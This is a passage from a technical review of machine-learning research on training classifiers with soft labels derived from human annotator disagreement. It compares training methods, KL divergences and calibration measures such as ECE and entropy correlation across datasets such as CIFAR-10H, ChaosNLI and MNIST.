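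Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also simulated smaller datasets by drawing 5 to 50 votes per image from the full distributions. The evaluation still used the full distributions, and lower cross-entropy is better:

| Training method | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Label sampling | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| Multipass | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
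| Multipass, different vote order | 0.556 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.523 |

Hard labels did better than soft labels in all 12 comparisons. The average losses are equal, so the difference must come from the path that training takes. One possible explanation is that a constant soft label lets the network fit the errors in a small sample of votes, while hard labels that change during training make this harder. The advantage was larger for images whose sampled votes were further from the full distribution, which supports this explanation, but the correlation was only about 0.05 to 0.16.

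The statistical evidence is limited because each comparison had only five pairs of runs. If two methods were equally good, a given method would win all five pairs with probability 1/32, or 0.031, which is the smallest p-value the researchers' one-sided test can give. Nine of the 12 comparisons reached it. After a Holm correction for 12 comparisons, however, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.0042, which requires at least eight pairs, so no result could have passed, however large the effect. The 12 comparisons are also not independent, because they share the same soft-label runs. Soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that variation between runs is about as large as the differences between methods.

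The result was clearer in a further experiment, where the researchers kept each sampled answer for several epochs before drawing a new one. The cross-entropy rose from 0.503 with new answers every epoch to 0.546 when answers lasted five epochs, 0.605 for ten and 0.669 for 50. All five runs got worse under every delay. At 50 epochs per answer, the network receives only four answers per image in the whole run and trains on each one long enough to fit it.

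Although soft labels and sampled labels led to similar predictions, the networks had different weights. Label sampling found flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly as the weights change. Flatness is usually measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. This eigenvalue averaged 105 for label sampling, 104 for multipass and 242 for soft labels. Multipass uses a fixed order of votes, so flatter minima do not require new random draws during training. Flat minima also do not guarantee a good classifier, since the shuffled control had the flattest, with an eigenvalue of 18.

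The researchers confirmed that sampling adds the most noise where people disagree. The correlation between the entropy of people's responses to an image and the variance of the image's last-layer gradient was 0.94. They did not prove that this noise causes the flatter minima. They used only one dataset and one type of network, so the results might differ for language tasks or larger models.

### Theory on the advantages of soft labels

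Soft labels may speed up training because they remove sampling noise. Hinton and colleagues argued in their work on distillation that less variation in the gradient lets a small network learn from less data and with larger steps. Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026), in *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, proved a version of this for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. In these models, soft labels from a teacher and ordinary labels lead to the same final classifier, but late in training the classifier trained on soft labels is typically closer to it after the same number of steps. The advantage grows with the variance of the labels and disappears when each input has only one possible label.

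On CIFAR-10H, however, deep networks trained with label sampling reached 95 percent of their best score about 36 epochs earlier than those trained on soft labels. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to training near the minimum of a loss with a single minimum. The loss of a ResNet-18 has many minima, and the score was measured on images outside the training set.

The theorem also seems to conflict with the result of Ghosh and colleagues, in which exact probabilities and sampled answers lead to different classifiers, but the soft labels come from different sources. When the data are finite, the teacher that Xie and colleagues analyze has learned from the ordinary labels, so its outputs contain no new information about the right answers. Exact probabilities contain more information than one sampled answer. Fifty human votes are also more informative than one, but they still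 have sampling error.

Mandal, Lin and Srikant (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks*, calculated how many neurons are enough to classify the training data with an error below ε. If γ is the margin, a measure of how clearly the two classes are separated, the number is of order 1/(γ²ε) with soft labels and 1/γ⁴ times a logarithmic factor with hard labels. When γ and ε are both 0.01, this gives about a million neurons for soft labels and a hundred million for hard labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

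Both figures are upper bounds, so hard-label training might need fewer neurons than its bound suggests. The proof also makes strong assumptions: there are two classes, the network has two layers and only the hidden layer learns, the soft labels come from an infinitely wide teacher network, and the data are perfectly separable, with one right answer per input. Singh and colleagues cite the result as an advantage for ambiguous data, but it applies to inputs that are hard to separate, not to inputs on which people legitimately disagree.

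An experiment by Mandal and colleagues is consistent with the theory. They trained small networks to separate MNIST digits above 4 from the rest, using either the correct labels (hard labels) or the outputs of a network with 512 hidden neurons (soft labels). With four hidden neurons, the small networks reached 95.6 percent accuracy on soft labels and 88.8 percent on hard labels. With eight, the figures were 96.6 and 95.8 percent, so the advantage of soft labels shrank from 6.8 percentage points to 0.8.

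### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The KL divergence in the training loss, D(p‖q), weights each class by the share of people who chose it. Researchers call it the forward KL. The reverse KL weights each class by the network's probability instead:

D(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The reverse KL, like the forward KL, has its minimum of zero at q = p. People often claim that minimizing it makes a classifier put all its probability on the most popular answer, and Singh and colleagues wrongly state that for p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) it is lowest at (1, 0, 0). Its value there is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51.

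Amos gives the gradient of the reverse KL for class k as qₖ(sₖ − Σⱼ qⱼsⱼ), where sₖ = log(qₖ/pₖ). For the overconfident output (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), this is about (0.16, −0.12, −0.04), so training would lower the probability of 3, as it does with the forward KL.

The reverse KL favors a single peak, or mode, only when the model cannot represent the target. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) illustrates this by fitting one bell curve to a distribution with several peaks. Minimizing the forward KL spreads the curve across the peaks and the unlikely region between them, while minimizing the reverse KL fits it to one peak if the peaks are far enough apart. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, considers a model that must choose one component of a mixture whose components do not overlap. The reverse KL is then exactly −log π, where π is the weight of the chosen component, so minimizing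 it selects the component with the largest weight.

For the ambiguous digit, the surprise of each answer, −log π, is lowest for 3. The best output is therefore (1, 0, 0) only if the classifier has to be certain. A softmax classifier does not have to be certain, since it can output any distribution without zeros.

A network can still be too limited to match every target. Suppose it cannot distinguish two photographs, so it must give both the same output. For one photograph, 99 percent of people answer "cat" and 1 percent "dog", and for the other they split evenly. The forward KL is lowest when the network gives "cat" the average of the two human probabilities, 74.5 percent. The reverse KL is lowest at a more confident answer, about 91 percent, which comes from the normalized geometric mean of the two distributions.

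The forward KL is better suited to training than the reverse KL, which is infinite for every softmax output if nobody chose one of the classes. Most CIFAR-10H images would therefore need pseudo-counts under the reverse KL. The forward loss is also linear in p, the distribution of human responses, so the losses on single answers average out to the correct loss. This doesn't hold for the reverse KL because it contains the logarithm of p.

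### Label smoothing, mixup and distillation

Label smoothing takes a hard label and moves a fixed share α of the probability to an even split over all K classes:

target = (1 − α)e_y + α/K

With α = 0.1 and three classes, every image labeled 3 gets the target (0.933, 0.033, 0.033), whether or not it looks like a 5. These targets discourage extreme confidence but don't indicate which images are ambiguous.

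Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* that label smoothing improves calibration to outcomes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.150 to 0.024. Smoothing also removed information about similarities between classes. On MNIST, a teacher trained with smoothing had a lower error rate than one trained without it (0.59 percent compared with 0.67 percent), but its student had a higher error rate than the other teacher's student (0.91 percent compared with 0.74 percent).

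Kohli tested whether smoothing could replace human votes on ChaosNLI. The KL divergence from the human responses was 0.226 with hard labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing setting and 0.136 with soft labels, so smoothing achieved more than half of the improvement without extra annotation. It did not improve the entropy correlation, which was 0.487 with hard labels and 0.446 to 0.489 with smoothing. With α = 0.5, smoothing had a lower divergence than soft labels on the most ambiguous third of the items (0.143 against 0.167) but a much higher one on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Adding the same uncertainty to every item can therefore reduce the average divergence without teaching the network where people disagree.

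Mixup blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 70 percent cat and 30 percent truck gets those two probabilities as its target. The target therefore reflects the mixing ratio rather than how the image looks to people. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022) reports that people asked to label such blends often gave some probability to classes other than the two that were blended. This may help explain why mixup had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10H but a lower entropy correlation than majority labels.

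The soft labels in distillation can differ for every image, as human votes do, but they reflect which classes the teacher network confuses. Dividing the logits of both networks by a temperature T changes the gradient to (q − p)/T, where p and q are now the softened outputs of the teacher and student. Higher temperatures also bring these outputs closer together, so the gradient shrinks roughly as 1/T². Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the soft loss by T² when they combine it with a hard-label loss. At very high temperatures, if each network's logits average zero, the gradient is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(KT²), where zᵢ and vᵢ are the student's and teacher's logits and K is the number of classes. The student then learns to copy the teacher's logits directly.

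*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) reviews an argument that a good teacher is one whose probabilities are close to the true class probabilities, even if another teacher is right more often. A teacher used to train a classifier to reproduce human responses would likewise need outputs close to the response distribution, but a network's uncertainty can be far from it. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to label synthetic images that a network had generated by blending two digits. The original labels were based on another network's probabilities. For about a third of the images, people's most common answer differed from the original label.

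## Measuring whether a model is uncertain where people are

Suppose 70 percent of people call a blurry photograph a cat and 30 percent call it a dog. One classifier gives cat a probability of 0.70, dog 0.28 and truck 0.02. Another gives cat 0.70, dog 0.02 and truck 0.28. Both choose the majority label, and both have the same entropy because their outputs contain the same three numbers. But only the cat–dog model divides its probability roughly as people do. The table compares the two models on the common measures:

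| Measure | Cat–dog model | Cat–truck model |
|---|---|---|
| Top class matches the majority label | yes | yes |
| Probability of the top class | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Entropy (people: 0.61) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Second class matches people's second choice | yes | no |
| Cross-entropy against people's answers | 0.63 | 1.42 |
| KL divergence from people's answers | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Brier score | 0.001 | 0.157 |
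| Total variation distance | 0.02 | 0.28 |

Accuracy, entropy correlation and the usual calibration error depend only on the first three rows, so this image affects them equally for both models.

### Measures of distance

Accuracy is the share of items for which the model's top class matches the majority label. It ignores the model's uncertainty, so on an item that splits people 60/40, an output of 60/40 earns the same credit as 99/1. Singh and colleagues argue that judging models by accuracy alone penalizes honest uncertainty, though strictly speaking the 60/40 output loses no credit.

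Peterson and colleagues introduced second-best accuracy, which checks whether the model's second guess matches people's second most common answer. It separates the two models above, but it doesn't depend on how much probability the second class gets. It also has no clear meaning when everyone gives the same answer, and if only one person dissents, that person's answer determines which second guess counts as correct.

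Cross-entropy and KL divergence take into account every class that people chose. Cross-entropy includes the entropy of the human answers, so a score of 0.5 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. KL divergence subtracts that entropy, which makes it easier to compare across datasets.

The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and people's proportions, averaged over items. It ranges from 0 to 2 and gives much less weight to errors in rare answers than KL divergence does. Suppose one person in 51 calls a cat a dog. A model that gives dog 0.01 percent has a KL divergence of 0.08 and a Brier score of 0.0008. A model that gives dog 14 percent has almost the same KL divergence, 0.09, but a Brier score of 0.029. KL divergence can therefore penalize a confident model heavily for missing what may have been an accidental click, while the Brier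 score barely increases when a model fails to predict a rare but sincere answer.

Total variation distance is half the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, cite evidence that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. In LeWiDi-2025, a competition for systems that learn from disagreement, they replaced it with the Manhattan distance for unordered classes and the Wasserstein distance for rating scales. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move, to turn one distribution into the other, by how far it moves. If everyone rates a reply 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a model that predicts 3 with certainty and 4 for a model that predicts 6 with certainty, while the Manhattan distance is 2 for both.

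Absolute distances can favor a wrong prediction when each item has few votes. The competition's irony dataset has about five judgments per item. If 10 percent of people would call a reply ironic, there is a 59 percent chance that none of five raters will. The median vote share for "ironic" is then zero, and because the median minimizes the average absolute distance, a model gets the lowest average Manhattan distance by predicting zero. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are lowest on average at the correct 10 percent because they are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only the true distribution gets the best average score.

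### Entropy correlation and the level of uncertainty

Entropy correlation measures whether a model is more uncertain about the items that divide people more. Researchers calculate the entropy of the model's output and of the human answers for each item, then correlate the two across items. Plank traces the measure to a 2020 paper by Uma and co-workers. It doesn't show whether the model is uncertain between the right classes, or whether its top class is right. For example, a model that gave the blurry cat 70 percent dog and 30 percent cat would match the human entropy exactly.

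A correlation also stays high when the model's uncertainty is consistently too high or too low. Consider three photographs, each with two plausible classes:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 | Entropy correlation | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's minority share | 2% | 10% | 30% | | |
| Model that overstates doubt | 20% | 30% | 45% | 0.99 | 0.105 |
| Model with a constant output | 10% | 10% | 10% | undefined | 0.068 |

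The model that overstates doubt has an almost perfect correlation, although it gives the minority class ten times its true share on the first photograph. The constant model has a lower average KL divergence than this model, even though it cannot distinguish clear photographs from ambiguous ones.

Temperature scaling can produce this kind of error in a real network. It applies a temperature, as in distillation, but only after training, usually to make an overconfident model less certain. With two classes, it can make every output much too certain or much too uncertain without changing how the items rank by entropy. The ranking can change with three classes, but it hardly did in Kohli's experiments. For a model trained on hard labels, temperature scaling improved the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.212, while the entropy correlation only rose from 0.487 to 0.491.

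Kohli also splits the Brier score into parts that partly separate these two kinds of error. For each class, Kohli groups items by the model's predicted probability. Reliability is the squared gap between the average prediction and the average human share in each group, so it measures errors in level. Resolution measures how much the average human share differs from group to group. The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution, plus a constant for how much the human shares vary. Compared with hard labels, label smoothing reduced the reliability error from 0.033 to 0.012 but barely changed resolution (0.160 to 0.161). Soft labels improved both, to 0.005 and 0.171.

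Resolution rises when a model separates items by class, as well as when it recognizes ambiguity. Kohli writes that a model with the same uncertainty for every item would have a resolution near zero, but such a model can score higher by separating items by class. This would explain why label smoothing scored far above zero.

### Calibration error against a majority label

Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. Researchers sort items into bins by the probability of the model's top class, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

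ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of items in bin m and N is the total. If a model is 90 percent confident about each of 100 items and correct on 90 of them, those items contribute no error.

ECE can penalize a model for reproducing the distribution of human answers when predictions are scored against the majority label. Suppose people split 60/40 on each of 100 photographs, and a model outputs the same split for each. Its top class always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100 percent, its confidence is 60 percent, and its ECE is 0.40. To reduce the ECE to zero, the model would have to assign probability 1 to the majority label for every photograph.

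*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the problem on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI. It compared RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on single labels, with an "oracle" that outputs the exact proportions of the 100 human answers to each pair. The oracle had an ECE of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14.

Since the oracle always matches the majority, its ECE is 1 minus the average majority share. This is unusually large on ChaosNLI, which uses pairs chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them. On CIFAR-10H, where about 95 percent of answers match the official label, a perfect model would have an ECE of at most about 0.05. The distortion therefore matters much more for contested sentences than for most photographs. It doesn't arise when the reference label records an outcome, such as the digit a writer intended, because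 ECE then measures calibration to outcomes.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between training methods. In Kohli's experiments on ChaosNLI, hard labels gave a much better ECE than soft labels (0.036 versus 0.098), but soft labels gave a better KL divergence, Brier score and entropy correlation.

A model can also have a low ECE but match the human answers poorly. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the human answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. They chose the temperature using the test items, so this is an optimistic estimate of what the method can do. After scaling, RoBERTa had fewer very large errors but also fewer near-perfect matches. Its average entropy went from 0.26 below people's to 0.12 above.

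To judge how large these errors are, Baan and colleagues built two artificial classifiers, each of which used 20 of the 100 human votes per item as its prediction. Their error distributions were nearly identical, with a total variation distance of 0.022. RoBERTa's error distribution was 0.500 away from theirs before scaling and 0.454 after.

*Same Target, Different Basins* shows an even simpler failure. The control network trained on shuffled response distributions classified only 12 percent of images correctly, yet its ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.070 for networks trained on majority labels. A network that has learned nothing can have a low ECE if its confidence is as low as its accuracy.

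### What researchers use instead

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model with people item by item. They use total variation distance to compare the whole distributions, the difference in entropy to compare the amount of uncertainty, and a check on whether the model ranks all the classes in the same order as people. The sign of the entropy difference shows whether a model is too certain or too uncertain, which entropy correlation does not. RoBERTa ranked all three classes correctly for 62 percent of the items, but got the top class right for 74 percent.

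In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) keep ECE but change the labels they compare the model with. They draw a label for each item from the human response distribution, calculate the ECE, and average the result over 100 draws. By this measure, a model that assigns 60 percent probability to an answer that 60 percent of people give has no systematic error.

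Tao and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with three groups of points. The labels were certain for two groups and split 70/30 for the third. They trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling with majority labels reduced the ordinary ECE from 3.25 to 1.11 percent but raised the ECE against sampled labels from 6.26 to 9.64 percent. Scaling made the network more confident, which moved its predictions closer to the majority labels and further from the 70/30 split.

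They found the same bias in a ResNet-50 tested on CIFAR-10H. Fitting the temperature to majority labels gave a value of 2.03 and an ECE of 4.29 percent against sampled labels. Fitting it to the human proportions gave a temperature of 3.18 and an ECE of 1.51 percent. Using one randomly drawn human answer per image worked almost as well, with an ECE of 1.53 percent, because a single temperature depends on the average over thousands of images.

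Even with sampled labels, ECE depends only on the probability of the top class, so the cat–dog and cat–truck models would score the same. Isotonic regression, one of the methods Tao and colleagues tested, adjusts the top probability to match how often people agree with the model's top class. It had the lowest ECE on the ResNet-50, 0.72 percent, but its Brier score was 0.115, slightly worse than the 0.112 from temperature scaling with majority labels. Tao and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score and cross-entropy against the human proportions.

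Other recent work also relies on distance from the whole human distribution. *Same Target, Different Basins* treats ECE and entropy correlation as secondary to cross-entropy. Pavlovic and colleagues use KL divergence, check it with the Brier score, and report unanimous and divided items separately so that errors on hard items are not obscured by good results on easy ones. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reports accuracy together with total variation and Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence but is symmetric and stays finite when a class has no votes. It also reports a rank correlation between human and model uncertainty.

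Using a proper score together with entropy correlation is sensible. The score is sensitive to errors in how uncertain the model is and in which classes it is uncertain between, while the correlation measures whether its uncertainty rises and falls with people's. Both need enough votes per item, because sampling error limits how well even a perfect model can score.

### Networks trained on single labels

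Singh and Pakrashi (2026) measured how well the uncertainty of ordinarily trained models matches human uncertainty in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* They fine-tuned eight image networks from three families on one label per image, then tested them on CIFAR-10H and FER+. FER+ contains small grayscale photographs of faces, each labeled by up to ten people who chose one of eight emotions.

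The rank correlation between each network's entropy and the entropy of the human votes ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropies of all eight networks raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.36 on CIFAR-10H and 0.57 on FER+. The networks' uncertainty therefore contains only limited information about human disagreement.

Singh and Pakrashi also counted how often all eight networks chose the same class and how often all the people did:

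| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and networks both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, networks unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People unanimous, networks divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People and networks both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

The 50.4 percent overstates how many of these photographs are ambiguous. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes per image, and a single different vote makes an image count as divided. If people misclick 1 percent of the time, about 40 percent of the images that everyone sees the same way will get at least one stray vote (1 − 0.99⁵¹). With ten votes per image, as in FER+, the figure is about 10 percent. Stray clicks are likely in CIFAR-10H, because participants worked quickly and could fail some of the attention checks without being removed.

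Singh and Pakrashi set no minimum number of dissenting votes. They report that disagreement on CIFAR-10H is mostly slight. The average entropy is 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most of the divided images are well below that. One dissenting vote out of 51 gives an entropy of 0.042 and two give at least 0.072, which suggests that most of the divided images had only one dissenter. But Singh and Pakrashi mention the slight disagreement only to contrast the two datasets. They don't use it to qualify the 50.4 percent, and their abstract describes these images as having "multiple valid classifications". A count that required, say, 10 percent of people to dissent would be more informative. Most of the networks misclassified only 8 of the 5,044 divided images.

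Singh and Pakrashi also conclude that agreement between networks does not separate the images that people agree on from those that divide them. The difference is small on CIFAR-10H, where the networks were unanimous on 93 percent of the images that people agreed on and 78 percent of those that divided them. But their counts for FER+ give 81 and 46 percent, a much clearer separation.

The correlations are better evidence of a mismatch than the counts, because they don't treat one dissenting vote like an even split. But stray clicks probably also lower the correlations on CIFAR-10H, because they have a large effect on the ranking when most images have little or no disagreement. Singh and Pakrashi also note that the training labels for FER+ were majority votes, while those for CIFAR-10 were not. The datasets differ in subject, number of raters and amount of disagreement as well, so the comparison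 cannot show which difference matters.

Discarding uncertain predictions does little to remove the images that people disagree about. When Singh and Pakrashi kept only the images for which the networks' average confidence was above 0.95, the average human entropy fell from 0.075 to 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.247 to 0.156 on FER+. The networks were therefore highly confident about many of the FER+ faces that divided people.

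## What soft-label training changes in a classifier

Much of the interest in soft labels comes from two experiments that Peterson and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10H. They concluded that training on human responses makes a network's uncertainty more like people's and improves its accuracy. Later studies support the conclusion about uncertainty much more consistently than the one about accuracy.

### Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10H

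In one experiment, researchers first trained eight networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their official labels. They then fine-tuned each network on 9,000 of the CIFAR-10H images and tested it on the other 1,000. They repeated the fine-tuning and testing ten times so that every image was in the test set once. They compared five kinds of training target: official hard labels, mixup blends, class averages, each image's own response distribution, and one response drawn from that distribution in every epoch.

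The table gives the cross-entropy against human responses on the test images, for a network called VGG and for all eight networks.

| Fine-tuning target | VGG | Range over eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.46–0.82 |
| Official hard labels | 0.54 | 0.42–0.65 |
| Mixup | 0.47 | 0.36–0.63 |
| Class averages | 0.42 | 0.33–0.44 |
| Per-image soft labels | 0.34 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Sampled answers | 0.35 | 0.27–0.35 |

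The worst network trained on per-image soft labels matched people's responses more closely than the best network trained on hard labels. Training on sampled answers gave almost the same results as training on soft labels, differing by at most 0.01 for any network, as expected because the two losses are equivalent.

These figures understate the relative improvement because they include the entropy of the human responses, which averages about 0.17 nats on CIFAR-10H when converted from Singh and Pakrashi's figure. Subtracting this entropy leaves the KL divergence, which is the avoidable part of the error. For VGG, it is about 0.37 after fine-tuning on hard labels and 0.17 after fine-tuning on soft labels, a reduction of more than half.

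In Peterson and colleagues' results, mixup brought three of the eight networks closer to human responses than class averages did, which contradicts their statement that mixup was less effective than every method that used human responses. With ResNet, mixup scored 0.36 (lower is closer), compared with 0.42 for class averages and 0.35 for per-image soft labels. With Shake-Shake, the most accurate of the eight, mixup scored 0.63, worse than hard labels (0.51). A network can therefore come close to human responses without training on any, but this depends heavily on the type of network.

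When the researchers scored the networks against the official labels instead, seven of the eight had slightly higher cross-entropy after fine-tuning on soft labels than after fine-tuning on hard labels (0.10 compared with 0.07 for Shake-Shake). This is to be expected. If one person in ten sees a dog in a photograph of a cat, a network that reproduces this split gives "cat" a probability of only 0.9, which raises its cross-entropy slightly when the official label is "cat". Peterson and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall, but they give no accuracy figures for this experiment.

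### Training from scratch

Soft labels raised accuracy in the other experiment, in which the same eight types of network started with random weights and trained only on CIFAR-10H images. The test set was the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which these networks had not trained on. Average accuracy was 83.5 percent with hard labels and 84.5 percent with soft labels, and every network improved. The cross-entropy against the official labels fell from 0.7 to 0.5. Peterson and colleagues also found gains on images less similar to the training images and under adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network.

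Soft labels lowered the loss against official labels here but raised it slightly in the fine-tuning experiment. The results probably differ because networks trained on only 9,000 images make many more mistakes, and a confident mistake adds a lot to the cross-entropy loss. The researchers found that networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. They show this in a chart without giving the numbers.

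Soft labels improved the networks' second guesses more than their first, raising second-best accuracy by about 5 percent on average. This makes sense because hard labels contain no direct information about second choices.

### Small classifiers on fixed features

Singh and colleagues tested soft labels on text as well as images. They used existing networks to convert each item into a fixed list of numbers, then trained only a small two-layer classifier on those numbers, so the labels could not change how the existing networks represented the items. The hard labels were the majority labels from the same votes as the soft labels, so both always had the same top class.

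The researchers used three datasets. They took 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and 3,700 texts from POPQUORN, which people had rated on five levels of politeness. They also selected 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H to cover the range from agreement to strong disagreement, since clear photographs would dominate a random sample. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Dataset | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels | Change in KL divergence |
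|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | −13% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | −16% |
| Selected CIFAR-10H images | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | −32% |

The KL divergence fell by about 20 percent on average over the three datasets. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32 percent, but that is the figure for the photographs alone. The improvement is still much larger than the variation between runs on each dataset.

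Accuracy improved only on ChaosNLI, and the labels may not fully explain the gain. The researchers chose the training settings separately for each kind of label, by the lowest validation loss. On ChaosNLI, this gave the soft-label classifier a learning rate ten times as high as the hard-label classifier's, and up to 20 epochs instead of 15. With hard labels, the validation loss started to rise earlier because the classifier was becoming too confident. Choosing settings by this loss favors slow, short training, which may have lowered the hard-label classifier's accuracy somewhat.

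Entropy correlations also rose, from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI, from 0.35 to 0.49 on the photographs, and by 24 percent on POPQUORN, but none reached 0.5. Singh and colleagues summarize the three results as a 61 percent improvement. Most of that comes from ChaosNLI, where the correlation more than doubled only because it started so low.

Kohli's results suggest that the fixed features limited these classifiers. On ChaosNLI, even Kohli's hard-label model had a lower KL divergence (0.226) and a higher entropy correlation (0.49) than Singh and colleagues obtained with soft labels. Comparisons between separate studies are rough, but the network seems to have mattered more than the type of label.

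### Separating corrected labels from soft labels

New human answers can improve a classifier by correcting mistakes in the old labels. If a dataset wrongly labels a 7 as a 1 and six people all call it a 7, training on either their response distribution or their majority label fixes the error. Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels with official labels, so their results combine the effect of corrections with the effect of training on a distribution. Corrections probably matter little on CIFAR-10H, because about 95 percent of individual answers match the official labels. The most common answer can therefore differ from the official label on at most about a tenth of the images, and probably does on far fewer.

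Pavlovic and colleagues designed their study to separate the two effects. They collected new answers for about 3,000 MNIST digits and 2,500 images from Ambiguous-MNIST, the synthetic digits that a network generated by blending two digits. The 480 participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, and about six people judged each image. The majority label changed for about 3 percent of the MNIST digits and 33 percent of the synthetic ones. These shares are not estimates for the full datasets, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult images.

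To build the soft labels, the researchers counted "unsure" as half of a "yes". Someone who said "yes" to 3 and "unsure" to 5 contributed a probability of 0.67 for 3 and 0.33 for 5. Anyone who rejected all ten digits contributed to an eleventh class for images that are not digits. Each image's soft label was the average of these contributions over everyone who saw it. Giving "unsure" the same weight as "yes" led to similar results.

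They then trained three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the soft labels, with six runs of each. Two were simple networks with one and two hidden layers, and the third was LeNet, an early image network. Comparing the results for original and majority labels shows the effect of relabeling, and comparing those for majority and soft labels shows the effect of softness. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, counting the new majority labels as correct.

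| Dataset and network | Relabeling, unanimous images | Relabeling, disputed images | Softness, unanimous images | Softness, disputed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | +0.6 | +1.7 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| MNIST, LeNet | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.6 | +2.9 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, one hidden layer | +14.0 | +1.3 | +6.0 | +4.6 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, two hidden layers | +9.0 | +0.7 | +7.1 | +6.3 |
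| Ambiguous-MNIST, LeNet | +14.8 | +4.4 | +4.0 | +4.4 |

On MNIST, where the original labels were already reliable, relabeling had little effect and softness added 1 to 5 points. On the synthetic digits, relabeling helped most with the unanimous images, which have a clear answer that the original labels often missed. It helped less with disputed images, which often have no clear majority answer to replace the original label. Softness added 4 to 7 points on both kinds of image.

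The effect of the labels' source can be cleanly separated from the effect of their softness only for MNIST. The original labels for the synthetic digits are already soft because they are a network's output probabilities, so replacing them with majority labels changes their source and removes their softness at once.

The MNIST gains also depend on very few images. The test set has 457 digits, of which roughly 180 are disputed, so LeNet's gain of 2.9 points on the disputed digits amounts to five or six images. The gains on disputed digits were statistically significant for LeNet and the network with two hidden layers, but the other MNIST gains were small relative to the variation between runs. That variation reflects chance in training, not how much the results would change with different test digits.

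Relabeling the test set can itself change a classifier's measured accuracy. On the disputed MNIST digits, the same trained networks scored about 3 points higher against the new majority labels than against the original ones. A study that relabels both its training and test data could therefore report higher accuracy even if the network had not improved.

### Where the fit improves

Soft labels had a larger effect on the match with human responses, and for LeNet the improvement over majority labels was entirely on images that people disagreed about. The table gives LeNet's KL divergence from the human soft labels:

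| Test images | Original labels | Majority labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unanimous | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.181 |
| MNIST, disputed | 2.214 | 1.661 | 0.669 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous | 0.529 | 0.266 | 0.262 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | 1.612 | 0.905 | 0.479 |

Training on soft labels instead of majority labels reduced LeNet's KL divergence on disputed images by 60 percent for MNIST and 47 percent for the synthetic digits. The two simpler networks improved by 33 to 41 percent. This fits the theory, since soft and majority labels differ only when people disagree.

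Relabeling also improved the fit, although Pavlovic and colleagues separate the two effects only for accuracy. On disputed MNIST digits, relabeling accounts for about a third of LeNet's total improvement in KL divergence, even though it changed few labels and did not raise accuracy. The class for images that are not digits may explain this. It never occurs in the original labels, so a network trained on them learns to give it almost no probability. If even one person judged an image not to be a digit, the KL divergence for that image is then very large.

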